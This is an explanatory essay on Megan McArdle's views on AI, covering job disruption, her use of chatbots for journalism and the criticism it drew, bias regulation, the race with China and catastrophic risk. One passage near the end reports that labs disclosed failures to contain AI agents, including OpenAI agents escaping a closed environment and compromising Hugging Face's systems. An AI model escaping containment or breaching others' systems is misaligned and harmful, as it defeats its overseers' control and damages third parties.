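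Several economic writers expect the disruption to stay limited or to come slowly. *AI anxiety*, in Faster, Please!, stresses how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to everyday use in a business. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that well-paid work concentrates there. His one exception is mediocre AI, not superintelligence. The danger is presumably a system that can replace people without making anyone much richer, so McArdle's descendants would gain very little from a disruption like the one the Luddites suffered.

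Her forecast looks about half right so far. As she predicted, the first work to go includes a lot of what graduates do. But seniority has protected people better than she implied, and professionals her age have so far had less to fear than their children. The warehouse advice from the parents she imagines may turn out to be the most accurate part of the column.

### Her own trade

In late March 2026 McArdle described on X how she uses chatbots in her job. The Handbasket's *Refusing to accept an AI-poisoned future of journalism* quotes her list. She has them find things to read, explain confusing passages in academic papers, transcribe interviews, argue against her column's thesis, suggest cuts when she is over length, sharpen podcast questions, and run a final fact check on "columns and editorials", which suggests that she also works on some of the Post's unsigned editorials. She advised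 other journalists to treat a chatbot as a mix of intern, first-pass editor and fact-checker, and to use it for "grunt work", not to "inspire" them.

The reaction was harsh. One person on X called it "genuinely an insane thing to admit", according to Every's *Writing With AI Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), and a philosopher at Rutgers thought she would at least have been fired in a healthier media culture.

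Becca Rothfeld, a New Yorker critic who had recently left the Post, made the most specific accusation. In *new writing + a scandal in plain sight*, on the newsletter A Fete Worse Than Death, she said that McArdle was breaking the Post's rules and urged readers to write to its standards desk. The Post promises in its AI policy to be "transparent about how and when we use AI", and McArdle's columns carried no notes about her use of it. Her announcement on X was a kind of transparency, but it doesn't reach someone reading the column in an Oregon newspaper.

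Rothfeld's other charges are weaker. The Post's policy allows AI for jobs such as sifting through documents if staff verify the results, and a final check by machine does no harm if a person has already checked the facts. Rothfeld also wrote that McArdle often asks AI for story ideas. But Khanya Mtshali, who was just as hostile in Africa Is a Country, reported that McArdle was emphatic that she doesn't, and the "inspire" remark supports this. McArdle had once asked a chatbot for a column in her own style, as an experiment, and discarded the result because it didn't sound like her.

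Mtshali thought the mistake was to treat research and revision as secondary to writing. The tedious parts are where a writer finds out that the original idea was wrong. The journalist Charlotte Alter made a similar point in a line that Every quoted: "Research is thinking. Outlining is thinking. Writing is thinking." This is a serious objection to having a machine find the reading, because a columnist can't notice what it left out. The objection is weaker against using a machine to transcribe or to suggest counterarguments, which most columnists should consider more often.

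The Handbasket objected on behalf of people with less secure jobs. Young journalists often start out doing the tasks that McArdle called grunt work, and if machines do them, it is hard to see how anyone enters the profession. The same pattern appears in American employment data. McArdle learned her trade before chatbots existed and can tell when one is wrong, but someone who starts out using them may never learn to spot their mistakes.

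Other journalists had gone much further than she had. Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune uses AI tools to write first drafts and had published more than 600 stories since the previous July. On 30 March the New York Times admitted that a freelance reviewer's AI tool had added material from a Guardian review to his copy. The opinion pages changed more slowly. In August 2026, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (beSpacific, 2026) reported that the news site Semafor had run a month of guest columns from the Post, the Times and The Wall Street Journal through an AI detector. The detector rated 10 of the 310 columns as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reported that Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion section, had restated its rule that staff may not let AI draft a column, a rule that McArdle's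 list would not break.

Jerusalem Demsas, who founded the online magazine The Argument, answered McArdle's critics there within days in *Yeah, this is going to suck*. The magazine bans AI-written articles but encourages its writers to use AI for research and preliminary fact-checking. Its practice is close to McArdle's, except that it also employs a human fact-checker. Demsas thought the anger had little to do with McArdle herself and came from journalists who could see an industry coming in which an editor feeds facts to a model and tidies up what it writes.

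Demsas shared the sympathy for the Luddites that McArdle had shown in Vancouver, and argued that people can stand in the way of progress and still have a legitimate grievance. Her example was the American musicians' union, which fought commercial recording in the 1940s, fearing it would kill live performance. Live music now earns far more than it did then, but many working musicians lost their livelihoods to jukeboxes and radios in bars and hotels. Demsas wrote that journalists are about to find out what their reporting and drafting is worth, and that it may be "much less than we thought".

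## What does she say about AI regulation and catastrophic risk?

McArdle opposes a government regulator for political bias in AI, and she wants America to win the AI race. She worries that AI could end in disaster but has said she can't judge how likely that is. Most of the evidence for these views comes from outside the column. Her clearest statement comes from a Technology Policy Institute interview of 19 March 2024, in which she was thinking aloud about TikTok and Gemini.

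### Who would work there?

After Gemini, some Republicans wanted a commission or a law to stop AI models from being biased against conservatives. McArdle thought the plan wouldn't achieve this, because policing tech companies on behalf of conservatives would take a lot of competent conservative bureaucrats. In her view, the civil service leans left and the right hasn't invested in training its own people. She had raised this with a few Republican staffers and felt they had no good answer.

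Her second objection was economic. She called technology the country's biggest and most productive sector and said a big bureaucracy would hold it back by "making it afraid all the time".

McArdle's staffing objection is advice to Republicans and gives Democrats no reason to oppose the commission. She could have added that even if Republicans found the staff, the agency would outlast their government, and a later Democratic president could appoint commissioners with a different idea of bias. The economic objection should matter to both parties, but she did not estimate the loss from timidity. Companies can also become timid without a regulator, since public ridicule had just led Google to stop Gemini from answering many political questions.

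### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump issued a narrower measure on 23 July 2025, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy, and its preamble plainly alludes to Gemini's historical pictures. The models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its product. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. Vendors can meet them largely by providing documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

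This avoids much of what McArdle objected to, since it creates no commission and leaves private customers alone. The staffing problem she raised still applies on a smaller scale, because someone at each agency has to decide whether a model is neutral, and that person belongs to the civil service she described.

Trump's order doesn't seem to have changed consumer chatbots much. Almost a year after he signed it, OpenAI's model was still the most one-sided in the Post newsroom's test. That fits McArdle's doubts about what Washington can achieve here and suggests that OpenAI isn't very worried about the order, although companies may sell the government a different version of their chatbots.

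The federal government can also put a lot of pressure on an AI company as a customer, without any regulator. In a Post opinion piece, *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Democratic congressman Liccardo (2026) recalled that the Pentagon had purged Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency installed it on classified networks. That fight was over the limits Anthropic set on military use, so it isn't a test of the "woke AI" order.

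In December 2025 Trump also used the complaint about bias as a reason to remove regulation. His order against state AI laws, quoted in National Review's *Trump Is Correct*, claims that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models "to produce false results". This approach is closer to McArdle's instincts than a bias commission, but it divided Republicans. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) contrasts Vice President Vance, who wanted to stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, with Senator Marsha Blackburn. She had led the campaign against an earlier moratorium on state rules, arguing that it would let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

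### Opinions and kill switches

McArdle's argument is about policing opinion, so it doesn't settle whether the government should test AI models for danger. Testers can find out whether a model will break into a bank's computers, and that work requires engineers more than conservatives. People will always disagree about whether a toast to a senator is neutral.

Her remarks on TikTok in the same interview suggest where she might draw the line. The House had just voted to ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. She considered any company headquartered in Beijing effectively state-owned, and she found the app creepy. But she doubted that propaganda persuades many people who can also hear the other side, and she worried about the precedent. She suggested a less intrusive remedy, which was to make TikTok disclose which topics were going viral.

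But she was fine with keeping routers made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, out of American networks, because Beijing might otherwise have a "kill switch" for the phone system. So she accepts government control more readily when the threat is to infrastructure than to people's opinions.

By 2026 AI had become a threat to infrastructure too. Pethokoukis (2026), who writes the pro-market newsletter Faster, Please!, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had rattled Vance, who summoned the heads of AI companies to discuss small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. By McArdle's reasoning, a threat to infrastructure is a much better case for government action than an AI's rude answer about Brian Kemp.

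The administration then drafted an order under which AI labs would voluntarily show their most advanced models to national security agencies before release. Trump called off the signing in May 2026. The Glittering Eye's *Who Should Regulate What?* quotes a Post editorial that called the decision "good news" because even a voluntary review could have become a "government chokepoint". This argument applies McArdle's point about timidity to safety, but the editorial gave the Post's view, and nothing ties her to it.

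The companies still faced informal government oversight after the order was called off. In Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen had already described an "off the books" regulation in which the big AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. An informal system is quicker to change than a law. It is also a strange preference for a libertarian, because a company that must guess what officials want has as much reason to be afraid as one that must follow written rules, and the public can't see what the rules are.

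### The race with China

In a conversation with Weinstein on The Dispatch's podcast in the spring of 2025, titled *Why America Needs to Win the AI War*, McArdle argued that America must win the AI race. Her remarks about China a year earlier may partly explain why. She had said that there were strategic industries she wouldn't want China to own, and that the shortage of N95 masks during the pandemic had made her think harder about relying on rivals for critical supplies. Relying on Chinese AI to run hospitals and power stations would leave a country more exposed than buying Chinese masks.

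She has also warned against this kind of fear. In the 2024 interview she made fun of Michael Crichton's novel *Rising Sun*, in which far-sighted Japanese companies outcompete a decadent America. Crichton published it in 1992, when Japan's stock market had already crashed and its long stagnation was beginning. McArdle said she had lived through many such scares and trusted America's openness to overcome the next one. That confidence should make her slower to believe that any particular delay will lose the race with China, even if she still favors competing.

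People now cite the race with China as an argument against several kinds of delay. The Washington Examiner's *Stalling on AI helps China. Unchecked growth shifts the bill to families* (2026) describes a dispute over data centres in which one side sees each local hold-up as "a direct gift to Beijing" and the other sees households paying for the electricity. In summer 2026, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!, doubted that any slowdown would happen, partly because of China. He may be right, but predicting that governments won't slow down is different from arguing that they shouldn't. The race is also a weaker argument against testing, since America gains little by being first to build a model it can't control.

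On her podcast, "Reasonably Optimistic", on 30 October 2026, McArdle and Kevin Roose, author of *The AGI Chronicles*, discussed why the AI race is so hard to slow and whether governments can shape what follows. The Washington Post (2026) described the race as one "no one seems to know how to stop", which is more a description of the problem than a position on it.

### Her guest's views and her own

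Earlier in 2026 she had interviewed Dean Ball about AI governance in *Where AI will be in a year — and in a decade*, another episode of the Washington Post podcast. They discussed what it would take to rein in AI and who controls it when companies set their own limits on its use. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He and McArdle both distrust early regulation, so their views are easy to confuse, but he has worked his out in much more detail.

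Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called Ball "very sceptical" of most proposals for governing AI when he appeared on the show. Ball's main fear was that America would lock itself into a bad arrangement and bring about the future it was trying to avoid. He thinks democratic governments are supposed to react to problems more than anticipate them. Yet according to Wiblin, Ball also thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he regards AI-assisted bioweapons as "a real threat model, obviously". He opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He supported the state's later SB 53, which requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

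Ball's example partly supports McArdle, because he takes catastrophe seriously and still thinks most regulation is premature. He also shares a version of her concern about staffing. The Hoover Institution (2026) summarised his conversation with the economist Russ Roberts as raising the possibility that AI's greatest powers will arrive when the Republic is "least equipped to govern it". But Ball had to look at the risks before deciding which rules were worth having, and he ended up supporting some.

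### "No way to assess"

McArdle hasn't always avoided discussing catastrophe. When her hosts asked in March 2024 what worried her about the future, she began with AI. Her first fear was that a machine would decide that "carbon-based life forms are taking up valuable space" and that it would rather have server farms.

Her second came from an old science-fiction story in which robots must protect people from harm. The robots cook, play music better than anyone, and won't let people have knives. Life becomes what she called a "wiffle life", after the soft plastic ball, and people end up wanting to die but unable to kill themselves. She dated the story to the 1960s, but it sounds a lot like Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", from 1947. She read the story as a question about meaning, and asked whether people would turn into "useless aristocrats" once machines could do everything better.

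AI safety researchers worry both that a machine will pursue a goal people don't want and that it will follow a bad instruction exactly. The second fear is also a very libertarian one, since Williamson's robots behave like a safety regulator with unlimited powers.

A year later, in her TED talk, she set the doomsday scenarios aside because she had "no way to assess" them. There is a good case for this. She is an economics writer, and the people who build these systems disagree about whether they could kill everyone. When she discussed work, she could draw on the history of the Luddites, but there is no record of machines causing extinctions. A columnist who gives an estimate anyway is presenting a feeling as knowledge. She had also seen confident scares come to nothing, and readers can do less about the end of the world than about a threat to their jobs.

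However, being unable to assess a risk does not mean it is small. If the chance that AI kills everyone were one in a thousand, the expected toll would still be about eight million people. McArdle accepted this way of thinking only a month after the talk, when she told readers to become "AI preppers". It is hard to see why uncertainty should be a reason to prepare for losing a job but also a reason to stop thinking about something worse.

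McArdle could reply that a tiny probability multiplied by billions of lives can justify almost anything, including a permanent ban on technology that might cure diseases. The costs of regulation are uncertain too, and Lawfare published a complaint that lawmakers are imposing AI rules with "little to no empirical grounding". So ignorance is a poor reason for drastic action, but a much better one for inexpensive precautions and, above all, for finding out more. Testing models and reporting accidents do both, so having "no way to assess" the risk is a stronger argument for safety testing than against it.

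The risk has also become easier to assess since she spoke. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all, within a few weeks, disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such an escape is far from human extinction, but a doomsday scenario would need events like it, and outsiders can now count how often they happen.

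Some of the people building AI have also become more worried. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A columnist needn't accept Pachocki's judgment, but in 2026 she can ask him what he bases it on, as journalists ordinarily do.

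### Among her neighbours on the right

The centre-right had no single position on AI by late 2026. At one end, the International Center for Law and Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* argues that neither Washington nor the states know enough to regulate AI effectively. AEI, a free-market think tank, published a similar argument that neither level of government should regulate AI as such, because rules should apply equally to every technology. McArdle's doubts about the bias commission fit well with these arguments.

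Other conservatives want the government to do more. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) notes that conservatives have long passed laws to protect families, wages and national security when markets didn't. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) would address measurable harms to education, knowledge, emotional life and ethics before the larger, murkier dangers. McArdle also put off the murky dangers, but she kept the threat to employment, which that essay gives lower priority. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* reports that Republican bills in Congress tend to regulate how companies develop and deploy the models, while Democratic bills tend to target people who misuse them.

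Between these camps are people who want outsiders to examine AI models but don't want to give the federal government a veto. Pethokoukis responded "Yikes" to the idea of approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and proposed a report card instead. McArdle probably belongs in this group, near the sceptical end. She wanted TikTok to publish what its algorithm was promoting, so she would probably have little objection to AI companies publishing their safety tests, but would object much more to a federal office that could stop a release.
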